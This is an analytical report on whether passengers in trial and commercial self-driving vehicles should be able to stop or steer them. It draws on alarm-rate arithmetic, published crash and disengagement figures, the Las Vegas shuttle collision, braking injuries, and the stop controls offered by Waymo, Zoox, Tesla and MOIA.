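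The assumption that passengers notice 80 per cent of real dangers may be too high. In Sweden, 55 of the 76 participants (72 per cent) avoided the object, even though they all had instructions to supervise. If distracted passengers noticed only 30 per cent of real dangers, the share of alarms that were real would fall to 0.06 per cent in the mature service and 2.9 per cent in the prototype.

### When is an act worth permitting?

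An act can be worth permitting even if most alarms are false, provided a needless act does little harm. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm the act prevents when the alarm is real, and C the harm it causes when the alarm is false. On average, each act prevents pB of harm and causes (1 − p)C, so permitting it reduces harm overall when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C).

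If B is 10 and C is 0.01 for an emergency stop request, a thousand needless stops do as much harm as one useful stop prevents, and the threshold is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.1 per cent. For grabbing the steering wheel, B might be 5, because the attempt will often fail, and C might be 1, because the car may swerve into traffic. The threshold is then 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

With these values, the stop request is easily worth permitting in the prototype and only just worth permitting in the mature service. Grabbing the wheel is not worth permitting in either. Over a thousand prototype trips, stop requests would prevent 80 units of harm and cause 1, while grabbing the wheel would prevent 40 and cause 100. That result would reverse only if a successful grab prevented at least 12.5 times as much harm as a needless one causes. The Munich accidents make such a high ratio hard to believe in traffic,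 although the two needless takeovers on the empty Virginia track did no damage.

The case for stop requests in a mature service depends heavily on how much harm a needless stop does. If it did ten times as much harm as assumed, the threshold would rise to about 1 per cent and the service would fall well short of it. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes workplace-safety records, obtained by TechCrunch, that list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The injured were test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies, and one needed 175 days off work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Passengers did not request those stops, but braking that hard on request could injure them too.

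People may also press a button out of curiosity, as the Berlin shuttle riders did on 28 of 62 rides. If passengers on the mature service pressed as often, only about 0.002 per cent of presses would be in response to a real danger.

### Safety drivers, late alarms and dangerous places

A competent safety driver reduces the benefit of a passenger's act, because the driver would have prevented many of the crashes anyway. If the driver would prevent nine in ten, the average benefit of a stop request falls from 10 to 1, and passengers must be right about 1 per cent of the time for the request to be worthwhile. Passengers in the prototype are still above that threshold, at 7.4 per cent, but those in the mature service are not. The threshold for grabbing the wheel rises to 67 per cent.

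Grabbing the wheel may also do more harm when a safety driver is aboard, because two people and a machine could then be steering at once. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicts even with one person steering. In a simulator, 24 drivers had to correct an automated car that was silently steering into the path of a motorcyclist. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel. The more their forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, and some complained that it resisted their steering. A shouted warning avoids this problem, and a false one is only a distraction.

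Lack of time reduces the benefit further. Louw (2017) found that drivers who collided had started to avoid the hazard with less than about 3.3 seconds left, and that this late start predicted a collision better than how long they took to resume control. The passenger who sees the van two seconds away is already past that point. The quicker of the two people who intervened in Virginia took 2.3 seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to press a pedal that was right in front of them.

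If half of all real alarms came too late for a stop to help, the average benefit would fall from 10 to 5 and the threshold would double to 0.2 per cent, just above the mature service's 0.16 per cent. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because a late stop can still reduce the speed of the impact.

The calculation also treats frights as unrelated to where the danger is. Karakaya recounts a 1964 study that measured drivers' tension through electrical changes in their skin and found that it was related to the likelihood of accidents on different stretches of road. Later researchers criticised the method, but people are probably more nervous in dangerous places than in safe ones.

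Suppose roadworks account for half of the mature service's real imminent crashes but only a tenth of its harmless frights. Then 4 out of 504 alarms at roadworks are real, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 4 out of 4,504 elsewhere, or 0.09 per cent. A stop request passes the test comfortably at roadworks but narrowly fails it elsewhere. Other unusual conditions can also make an alarm more likely to be right. In July 2026, SlashGear reports, Zoox recalled all its vehicles after heavy smoke at the scene of a fire confused one of them. A passenger alarmed by a car driving towards smoke is more likely to be right than the average figure suggests.

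The cause of the passenger's fear also matters. A car that suddenly brakes or swerves has usually detected something, as it had in Virginia and in the Becker studies, and interfering then is risky. But a car that keeps driving towards an obstacle, like the Volvo in Sweden, may not have detected it. The passenger watching the van is in this second situation, so they are more likely to be right than a passenger frightened by hard braking.

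### Crash and disengagement rates in 2026

Published figures can replace some of the invented ones. The largest set comes from Waymo, a commercial robotaxi service rather than a trial. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and 0.01 crashes per million miles in which someone was seriously injured or killed. Assuming an average trip of five miles, that is one injury crash in about 300,000 trips.

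These are the company's own calculations, though they rest on crash reports that US regulators require. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body, also calculated that Waymo vehicles crash 68 per cent less often than human drivers. Domonoske adds that the human group includes very bad drivers. That matters for judging whether robotaxis are safe enough, but a passenger's chance of being right depends on the robotaxi's own crash rate.

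Passengers could not have foreseen all of these crashes. In 88 of the injury crashes, about half, one vehicle ran into the back of another, and Domonoske notes that human drivers still rear-end robotaxis. A passenger looking ahead will not see a vehicle approaching from behind, and a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision.

Tesla's service in Austin is closer to a trial, because each car carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025 (*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). At five miles a trip, that is one crash in about 11,000 trips. The figure leaves out any crashes that the monitors prevented, so the system alone would probably have had more. But the reports can include very minor contact. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact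 changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

For prototypes, the nearest substitute is the disengagement rate, or how often a human takes over from the system during testing. The California DMV (2026), the state's licensing agency, recorded more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the agency's data to calculate that Nuro, a developer of automated driving systems, had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles. That is one every 646 miles, or about one per 130 five-mile trips. The year before, Nuro had one every 2,044 miles.

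Nuro's figure counts disengagements rather than crashes, so it can't be compared directly with the invented prototype's one crash per hundred trips, even though the numbers look close. Safety drivers take over because of technical faults and many other concerns, and The Robot Report points out that each company decides for itself what to count. Nuro's rate may have worsened because its system got worse, it tested on harder roads, or its drivers became more cautious.

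The table below applies these rates to passengers' alarms. It uses the same assumption that passengers notice 80 per cent of real dangers, and both invented rates for harmless frights. Few disengagements are likely to prevent a crash, so the last row uses an assumed rate of one in a hundred.

| Basis for the rate of real imminent crashes | Rate per five-mile trip | Share of alarms that are real, with a harmless fright every 200 trips | Share of alarms that are real, with a harmless fright every 10 trips |
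|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 1 in 300,000 | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Tesla in Austin, reported crashes | 1 in 11,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Nuro, if every disengagement prevented a crash | 1 in 130 | 55% | 5.8% |
| Nuro, if one disengagement in 100 prevented a crash | 1 in 13,000 | 1.2% | 0.06% |

Only one entry exceeds the 16.7 per cent threshold for grabbing the wheel, and it is not credible. It assumes that every Nuro disengagement prevented a crash and that the car gives passengers a harmless fright less often than it nearly crashes.

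The results for stop requests fall on both sides of the 0.1 per cent threshold. Waymo's rate is below it even if passengers are rarely frightened. However, an injury crash does more harm than the average collision, and if preventing one were worth about 19 rather than 10, a stop request would break even. For Tesla and the more cautious reading of Nuro's figures, whether the rate reaches the threshold depends entirely on how often passengers are frightened for no reason.

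Companies report crashes and disengagements, but nobody seems to publish how often passengers are frightened. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some riders have experienced sudden stops and wrong turns, but gives no rate. An organisation running a trial could collect this data by asking passengers after each ride whether they had thought the vehicle was about to crash, then checking their answers against its recordings.

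## What has happened when passengers saw danger in real vehicles?

The best-documented case of passengers seeing a crash coming in a trial vehicle is a very slow collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, which dented a shuttle and hurt nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, would not normally investigate such a minor collision, but one of its officials explained in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019) that it did so because the vehicle was highly automated.

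### The Las Vegas shuttle

The shuttle was a Navya Arma on its first day of carrying passengers in a year-long pilot. Keolis, a public transport company, ran it on a 0.6-mile loop through central Las Vegas. According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), an attendant and seven passengers were aboard when the shuttle turned into a street where a lorry was reversing into an alley.

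The shuttle's sensors detected the lorry from 45 metres away and tracked it. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. At 3.1 metres, when the shuttle was moving at about half a mile an hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The lorry kept coming. The attendant and the passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant banged on the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's right front tyre hit it.

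The lorry driver had seen the shuttle enter the street and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and was turning his attention back to the right when he hit the shuttle. Police cited him for reversing into a one-way, exit-only alley.

A hand-held controller could have steered the shuttle and sounded its horn, but it was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual control but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's policy.

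The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the lorry driver reversed, expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room. It also found that the attendant contributed to the collision by not being in a position to take manual control. Keolis had told the federal government, in its application to import the shuttle, that its staff would be in such a position. After the crash, Keolis required attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it available throughout.

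City officials had cleared the shuttle of blame within hours, writing that it "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017). The shuttle had followed its programming, but Park (2019) argued in *Can We Trust Autonomous Vehicles?* that the lorry driver behaved as drivers always have in that situation and the shuttle did not. Park has a point, because a human driver who sees a lorry reversing across a street 45 metres ahead would usually hang back rather than drive to within 3 metres of it.

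### What could a passenger have done?

The passengers could do little that the attendant had not already tried. Two emergency stop buttons on the cabin wall turned off the motor and applied the brakes, which was no help in a stationary vehicle. An intercom connected the cabin to Navya's control centre in Lyon. Staff there could technically drive the shuttle remotely, but never did because the network delay made it unsafe.

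The people on board could have got out, since the doors had emergency release handles and opened on the kerb side, away from the corner that the lorry hit. But all seven people would have had to leave within eleven seconds, and the bump injured nobody.

A passenger could have helped more by watching the road behind the shuttle. Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist who was aboard, recalls in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* seeing about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty street there. He thinks most human drivers would have reversed into it, or at least used the horn. If the attendant had been holding the controller, a passenger could have told him the road behind was clear. Backing up 3 metres at walking pace would have taken two or three seconds.

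Zurschmeide also writes that the passengers had "plenty of time to watch it happen", and he used some of that time to take pictures. The attendant felt he had hardly any time in the same eleven seconds. Both accounts are believable, because Zurschmeide only had to watch, while the attendant would have had to open a compartment, switch to manual mode and start steering.

Stopping was the wrong response by the time the attendant pressed the button, because the shuttle was about 10 centimetres from where it would have stopped anyway, and once stationary it stayed in the lorry's path. Turning off the motor may have made it harder to escape, though the NTSB does not say how long it would have taken to get the shuttle moving again.

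Stopping much earlier would probably have prevented the collision. Suppose the shuttle was travelling at 10 mph when it began to slow, 30 metres from the lorry. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in just over 3 metres, leaving a gap of more than 25 metres. The lorry closed the actual gap of 3 metres in 11 seconds, at an average of about 0.27 metres per second. At that speed it would have needed over a minute and a half to cover 25 metres, and by then the driver would probably have finished reversing or looked to his right.

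Nobody had much reason to press the button that early, though, because the shuttle was slowing smoothly for a lorry it had obviously detected. In the simulator and test-track experiments, a car that was responding to a hazard usually dealt with it. The shuttle's response would have been adequate for a parked lorry, but this one was still moving. Passengers who see a vehicle slow down can reasonably conclude that it has detected the obstacle, but not that it has predicted how the obstacle will move.

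### When the stop causes the injury

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by EasyMile stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph, without a collision, on the Linden LEAP service in Columbus, Ohio. A passenger slipped from her seat onto the floor and had to seek medical attention. Muir (2020), in *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury*, reports that the organisers halted both of the service's shuttles until they could find the cause. Five days after the injury, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, suspended passenger services on all EasyMile shuttles in the US while it evaluated their safety.

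There is no suggestion that a passenger requested the stop. A vehicle travelling at 7.1 mph needs only about a second to stop at an ordinary braking rate of 3 metres per second squared. If the coefficient of friction between a passenger's clothes and a smooth seat is 0.3 (an assumed figure), friction can hold an unbelted passenger in place only up to roughly that rate. Harder braking will slide them forward, even at this low speed.

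The two shuttle cases weaken the argument for permitting emergency stops freely at low speeds. The earlier calculation assumed that a needless stop did a thousandth of the harm that a useful one prevented. In Las Vegas, the collision that a well-timed stop might have prevented damaged a fibreglass panel, while in Columbus an apparently needless stop led someone to seek medical help. Two incidents can't establish a ratio, but they show that low speed reduces the benefit of an emergency stop more than its harm, especially if passengers are frail, standing or not wearing seat belts.

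The injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers that SlashGear described are further evidence that braking can cause harm. They include sprains, back pain and whiplash, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

Some of the braking had no apparent purpose. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes 11 injuries in 2025, most from aggressive braking, reported by Transdev, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for reasons nobody explained. Zoox drivers said their cars had repeatedly braked abruptly, sometimes for debris that was not there. In other cases, the car stopped suddenly because an internal fault had shut down the automated driving system. A passenger might well mistake any of these stops for the start of a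 crash.

Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators, and Zoox called the number of injuries minimal for the distance its fleet had covered. Comparing injuries with miles is a fair way to judge the risk of a test driver's job. But the risk of letting passengers stop the car depends on how many hard stops it takes to injure somebody, and none of this coverage gives a count of hard stops. Test drivers work whole shifts in the car, so they also experience far more hard stops than passengers do, but they are watching the road, while a passenger may be bent over a phone.

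Sudden stops also endanger people behind the vehicle. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation after two motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's crashes and found that the cars' mistakes were almost always ones of excessive caution. One Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. If passengers could order an immediate stop anywhere, they could cause more incidents like that one.

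### When passengers needed the car to move

Some passengers in commercial robotaxis have been in danger because the car did not drive away. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo when a man began punching its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill them. Griffith reports in *The New York Times* that the car stayed still because Waymo's vehicles are designed not to move when a person is close by.

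The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing next to it, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The passengers could not have climbed into the front and driven off either, because the car's software does not allow it. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

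A stop button would not have helped Fulop, and getting out would have been dangerous. Working driving controls might have let him escape, but a terrified passenger accelerating with a man pressed against the car could easily have killed the man. A remote supervisor watching through the car's cameras would be better placed to choose a safe moment to move the car slowly forward, and six minutes is long enough to decide. Waymo's policy did not allow this while the man stayed close. Fulop objects to the policy and said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed.

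Other passengers drew the opposite conclusion from similar experiences. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author and speaker, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on electric bikes surrounded it and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He told Griffith that he felt safe inside, and that a human driver might have panicked or made matters worse. In 2024, two men harassed Amina Green while her Waymo waited for them to move. She felt like "a sitting duck" but still preferred the Waymo to a car driven by a stranger. None of the three riders was hurt, so they disagree mostly about how much control they would have wanted.

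A stationary car can also be dangerous because of where it has stopped. In the same article, Griffith describes a video of a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that stopped under a railway crossing gate, just short of the tracks, before a train sped past. Waymo said nobody was aboard. A passenger would have had good reason to get out, since they could not have relied on a stop request or a call to a remote supervisor to move the car before the train came.

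### When passengers notice nothing

Sleeping passengers can't intervene, and they are fairly common. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. One man woke to firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended.

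Before calling, remote staff try to wake the passenger through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras. If they can't tell whether the person is breathing, dispatchers in Austin treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

That is one of the few published figures for how often an alarm about a robotaxi passenger turns out to be serious. The alarms come from staff and concern illness, so the figure doesn't measure how often passengers are right when they fear a crash. Trained staff accept a false alarm rate of about 97 per cent because ignoring a real heart attack would be much worse. But ambulance crews sent to a sleeping passenger may be needed elsewhere.

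### Grabbing the wheel, changing seats and getting out

There seems to be no published account of a passenger grabbing the wheel of a trial vehicle because they expected a crash, or of one preventing a crash by pressing a stop control. The Berlin shuttle riders did press a stop button, but an interviewer had invited them to, and they wanted to see what would happen.

Evidence of passengers moving to the driver's seat is indirect. Waymo says staff look at live video from inside its cars only in "urgent circumstances", and Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* gives riders hopping into the driver's seat as an example. This suggests that riders have done it or that Waymo expects them to, but it doesn't show how often it happens or whether any of these riders were frightened.

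Stumpf's main story, from July 2026, is about staff intervening against passengers. Waymo's operations team called the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing a toy gel gun from one of its cars in San Mateo, California. The team disabled the car and told the pair that it was having trouble, which kept them inside until officers were ready. Nobody was hurt and the police praised Waymo. The lie could cause harm, however, if a passenger in a car that really has broken down remembers the story and doesn't believe staff.

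The evidence on passengers trying to leave is weaker still. The Daily Dot repeats a former passenger's claim that a Waymo stopped suddenly on a highway and that they could not get out. The outlet does not say how busy the road was or whether the passenger called for help. If the claim is true, the locked doors may have protected the passenger from traffic or trapped them in a car that another vehicle was about to hit.

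### What the records leave out

Official crash reports are a poor source of information on passenger interventions. They tend to leave out interventions that prevented a crash and false alarms that hurt nobody, because there was no crash to report. They tend to include an intervention only if it ended badly or failed to prevent an impact.

The reports also include a lot that has nothing to do with danger. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged, the institute estimated that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 per cent to the police.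 Axios adds that Waymo is the only major robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily, so even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a rate for the others.

News coverage is biased towards dramatic stories. *The New York Times* covered Fulop's six minutes, but Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, and almost nobody writes about a passenger who was briefly worried and then arrived home. The people quoted are often unusually good at attracting attention, such as a journalist, a public speaker and a technologist who writes. Coverage therefore probably exaggerates how often passengers are trapped and misses quieter incidents that passengers did not film or complain about.

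Reporters can also overstate what an intervention achieved. The Associated Press's *Feds* (2019) credits the Las Vegas attendant with halting the shuttle, but NTSB's figures show that it had almost stopped before he pressed the button. If a passenger had pressed it, the same wording would have credited the passenger with a rescue, even though the press made practically no difference.

Even a pilot with no known incidents would provide little evidence about rare behaviour. The Las Vegas shuttle carried 32,827 riders in its year-long pilot. If none of them had done anything dangerous, such as forcing the doors open while it was moving, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 32,827 by a standard statistical rule, or about one rider in 11,000. At that rate, there could be well over a thousand such acts a year on a service with 15 million annual trips.

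Regulators can ask for better records. When NHTSA allowed Keolis to import the shuttle, it required the company to report crashes within 24 hours, along with "near misses and difficult edge cases" that the system could not handle. Such reports could capture a passenger's well-timed stop if staff noted who pressed the button and what the vehicle was about to do.

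## How does a passenger stop control work?

The button the attendant pressed in Las Vegas cut the shuttle's motor and applied its brakes. A robotaxi passenger usually has a less direct control, which only sends the automated driving system a request to stop. The most detailed public account of such a control is the 2019 proposal from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group. It covers driverless ride-hailing cars that charge a fare. It does not cover trials, but a trial can borrow from it.

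### From the press to the restart

When a passenger presses the control, the car should immediately slow down or announce that it is about to stop. Otherwise the passenger may think the control is broken and try something else. The system then looks for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If there is none, the car makes a controlled stop in its current lane. It may switch on its hazard lights and wait until somebody, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to move. For a long wait, it needs a way to stay in place that works even when the system has no power.

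The consortium's examples of emergencies are a cabin fire, violence between passengers, a collapsed bridge and an earthquake. None is a crash that the car itself is about to cause. In a fire, passengers need to get out, so it is worth taking a few seconds to reach the kerb. If the car has not detected a stopped van, it has only those few seconds to stop, so it should brake in its lane immediately. With a single button, the system cannot distinguish between these kinds of emergency.

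The consortium wants developers to discourage unnecessary presses because the car may stop in live traffic. It suggests warning labels, careful placement and a control that takes two motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. It admits nobody yet knows which deterrents work best, and says research might point to policies like those railways apply to their emergency stops.

The proposal defines misuse as incorrect use by someone who misunderstands the system, and abuse as deliberately defeating a safety measure to make the vehicle do something its designers did not intend. The Berlin riders who pressed a button to see how the shuttle would react don't fit either definition neatly. An honest false alarm doesn't count as misuse either, because the consortium lets passengers decide what counts as an emergency.

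The consortium left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop. A passenger who presses the button on a fast road and then sees the car steer round the hazard has good reason to cancel, because stopping in that lane would create a new danger. But if one passenger has pressed the button to escape another, the attacker could cancel the request. A car that brakes and then speeds up again is also hard for the driver behind to predict. One compromise would be to let passengers cancel while the car is searching for a place to pull over, but leave the decision to staff once it has begun to stop in its lane.

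### A stop or a call

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2020) published a best practice that defines two separate functions. An emergency stop is a command that brings the vehicle to a controlled halt, after which fleet staff may restart it. An emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over. Both should be noticeably different from ordinary requests, such as stopping to pick up a friend.

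The best practice recommends a stop function, a call button, or both, so a call button alone is enough. This is weaker than the earlier 2019 proposal, which called for a stop function in every car that is always available.

According to its abstract, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) document addresses precautions against only "some types" of foreseeable misuse, and the industry had not agreed how to balance passengers' control against the risk of unexpected results in traffic. The June 2020 version seems to be the latest, as SAE's catalogue still listed it in July 2026, although AVSC revised its guidance on first responders in 2024.

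The document applies to commercially available vehicles, and its reasoning depends on that. In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Edward Straub, the consortium's director, wrote that such vehicles will be able to handle driving problems and internal faults, but that passengers might still want to stop for reasons "completely unrelated" to how well the system drives. He compared the control to the stop or call button in a lift, whose riders are not responsible for supervising it. The comparison works less well in a trial, where the organisation is testing the system's ability to drive.

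### How much warning a stop request needs

At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres every second. If a passenger takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger, reach for the control and press it, the car travels about 20 metres in that time. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes another 30 metres, for a total of 50. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, takes 11 metres instead of 30, for a total of 31.

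The van in the original example is 27 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time with either hard or gentle braking. When the passenger presses the button, fewer than 7 metres remain. The car would hit the van at about 19 mph with hard braking and about 26 mph with gentle braking. Hard braking would still be worthwhile because it removes about 60 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. If the passenger had to lift a cover first and that took half a second, the car would reach the van just as the passenger pressed the button.

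If the passenger takes t seconds to press the stop control, and the car travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a, the passenger needs t + v/(2a) seconds of warning to avoid a stationary obstacle. The table uses 1.5 seconds for t and assumes that the car brakes as soon as it receives the request. Any delay in the system adds directly to these times.

| Speed | Warning needed with gentle braking | Warning needed with hard braking |
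|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 1.9 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 15 mph | 2.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 30 mph | 3.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 60 mph | 6.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

At 5 mph, even a gentle stop would just avoid a van two seconds away. Harder braking is unnecessary in that case and can injure passengers even at low speed, as the Columbus shuttle's sudden stop did. At 60 mph, braking hard rather than gently shortens the stopping time by nearly three seconds, but a hard stop is also most dangerous to anyone following at that speed.

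A stop request is most useful when the car is heading steadily towards a stationary obstacle, such as a stopped vehicle, a flooded road or a closed level crossing, and the passenger sees it early. The system can brake in its lane on request even if it has not recognised the obstacle.

Stopping helps less when the other vehicle is moving. If an oncoming lorry has drifted into the car's lane, the lorry can still hit the stopped car, though at a lower combined speed. If another car is about to run a red light, stopping before the junction prevents the crash, but stopping halfway across may cause it. A stop request cannot move a stationary car out of another vehicle's path, which was the problem in Las Vegas.

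A request also fails if the part that should carry it out has failed. A button that acts directly on the motor and brakes avoids some of that risk, but the vehicle then stops wherever it is.

### What passengers can press in 2026

Most controls now in service send the car a request to pull over or connect the passenger to staff. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator, contains its passenger safety plan. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) covers its purpose-built robotaxi. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* covers its two-seat car, which began carrying the public in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026). *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, from Volkswagen's ride-pooling company MOIA, gives instructions to riders in a trial with safety drivers aboard. The Las Vegas shuttle is included for comparison.

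| Vehicle | What the passenger can press | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | The car looks for a safe place to stop, and the rider can cancel |
| Waymo | Rider Support button | Staff typically answer within 60 seconds |
| Zoox robotaxi | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | Staff confirm the request by audio, then the car stops when it is safe |
| Zoox robotaxi | Emergency Call Button on the ceiling | Staff answer and can ask the car to pull over |
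| Tesla Cybercab | Stop button on the ceiling | The car receives an "immediate pull over request", the ride ends and the passenger is connected to staff |
| MOIA trial vehicle | Red SOS/Stop button above the seat | The control centre answers, and the safety driver also helps |
| Navya shuttle, Las Vegas, 2017 | Emergency stop button on the cabin wall | The motor cuts out and the brakes come on |

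There seems to be no comparable English-language guide for riders of Apollo Go.

None of the robotaxi controls in the table clearly offers a hard stop in the lane. Zoox warns that its car may not pull over immediately. Tesla's button comes closest, but Tesla uses "immediate" to describe the request, so the car may not brake hard where it is. A call is slower still, and in 60 seconds at 30 mph a Waymo would travel about 800 metres.

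When Tesla's Austin cars carried safety monitors, only the monitor had a button to stop the car in its lane. According to Not a Tesla App, passengers had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons on the rear screen, while the monitor also had "Stop in Lane". Teslarati describes a monitor pressing it when the car seemed confused by a delivery truck parking in front of it. Reserving that control for staff makes sense, since they should be better at judging when a stop in traffic is worth the risk. But Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026) reports that Tesla began offering public rides without monitors in January 2026, and those rides have no staff aboard to press the button.

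Labels can mislead passengers too. MOIA's red button is labelled "Stop", but the company's instructions describe it as a way to call for help. A passenger who expects it to apply the brakes may waste a second or two waiting. MOIA also asks riders to talk to the safety drivers as little as possible and warns that misusing the red button may get them excluded from the trial. Both rules are reasonable on an ordinary ride, since chatter is distracting. But a frightened passenger might think they forbid shouting "Van!", which is much the fastest way to warn a safety driver. The instructions would be safer with an explicit exception for danger.

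Zoox's cabin creates another difficulty. Its four seats are arranged in facing pairs, so half the passengers in a full car face backwards and will not see a van ahead. They may instead feel a warning, because a motor pulls the seat belts tight for up to 20 seconds when the crash-avoidance system activates. A briefing could usefully explain that this is a sign the car has detected a danger and is already responding, since the tightening could terrify someone who doesn't know what it means.

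Waymo has added a function that would have helped in Las Vegas. If a situation outside the car is unsafe, the screen or app may let riders honk the horn or tell Waymo they urgently need support. Staff can also move a Waymo remotely, but only slowly, over a very short distance, and in very limited circumstances, such as getting it from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* says that using the emergency stop feature can trigger a safety recording, with clips of up to 30 seconds. These clips could provide some of the missing data on false alarms.

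### If someone touches the wheel or pedals

The companies whose cars still have driving controls forbid passengers to use them. Waymo's rider rules prohibit sitting in the driver's seat or touching the wheel, accelerator, brake or gear shifter. Waymo says it monitors important controls and can suspend accounts. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* prohibit attempts to take control with the wheel or pedals. Tesla North describes the wheel in these cars as disabled.

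It is less clear what a Waymo does if somebody grabs the wheel anyway. InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge'* reports that the driving controls do not work in autonomous mode, and that the car responds to interference by stopping safely and alerting staff. In its safety plan, Waymo promises a safe stop when someone tampers with the external sensors, but not when someone tampers with the wheel. Axios' *Go your own way mo* (2026) warns riders that rider support will come on the line. InsideEVs also quotes a commenter whose friend supposedly tried it and was scolded, which is weak evidence but consistent with the other accounts.

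If InsideEVs is right, grabbing a Waymo's wheel works as a clumsy stop request. The car stops and the passenger gets a phone call, but the passenger can't steer. This removes much of the danger of a needless swerve, but also any chance of steering round the van. But the wheel turns by itself during the ride, so it is probably still connected to the road wheels, and a strong pull may have some effect even if the software ignores it. Participants in the Munich simulator forced a stiff wheel round.

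Trial cars can give passengers access to more controls because the safety driver needs working ones. In instructions hosted by Texas's public safety department, Zoox (2025) describes test vehicles with a red button in the middle of the dashboard that disengages autonomous mode. A front passenger could probably reach it. Pressing it would end automated driving without the safety driver first deciding whether to do so, and a safety driver who was not expecting it would suddenly have to drive.

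The Zoox robotaxi and the Cybercab avoid the problem by having no steering wheel. The Cybercab does have a manual mode, controlled by a kind of joystick on the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that this mode is for first responders, who have to call Tesla and show a badge before using it.

### Passengers who cannot use the controls

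The stopping example assumes a passenger who can see the van, reach the control and press it within a second and a half, which many people cannot do. The Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) is the fullest study of what these passengers would need in a self-driving taxi. Lacuna Agency, a research company, ran it with Loughborough University. They recruited 91 people from the English Midlands, including 10 children aged 8 to 17 who took part with their parents, and made sure to include neurodivergent people and people with physical, hearing and visual impairments.

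Each participant put on a virtual-reality headset and experienced three of six emergencies, alone or in a group of four. The researchers repeated each 10-to-15-second scene to give people time to respond. The six emergencies were a pedestrian trying to open the taxi's door at a red light, a fellow passenger falling ill, a missed stop, a road blocked by a flood and a barricade, a fire in a taxi whose doors would not open, and a rear-end collision while the taxi waited at a light. Participants described aloud what they would do, then discussed it with a moderator.

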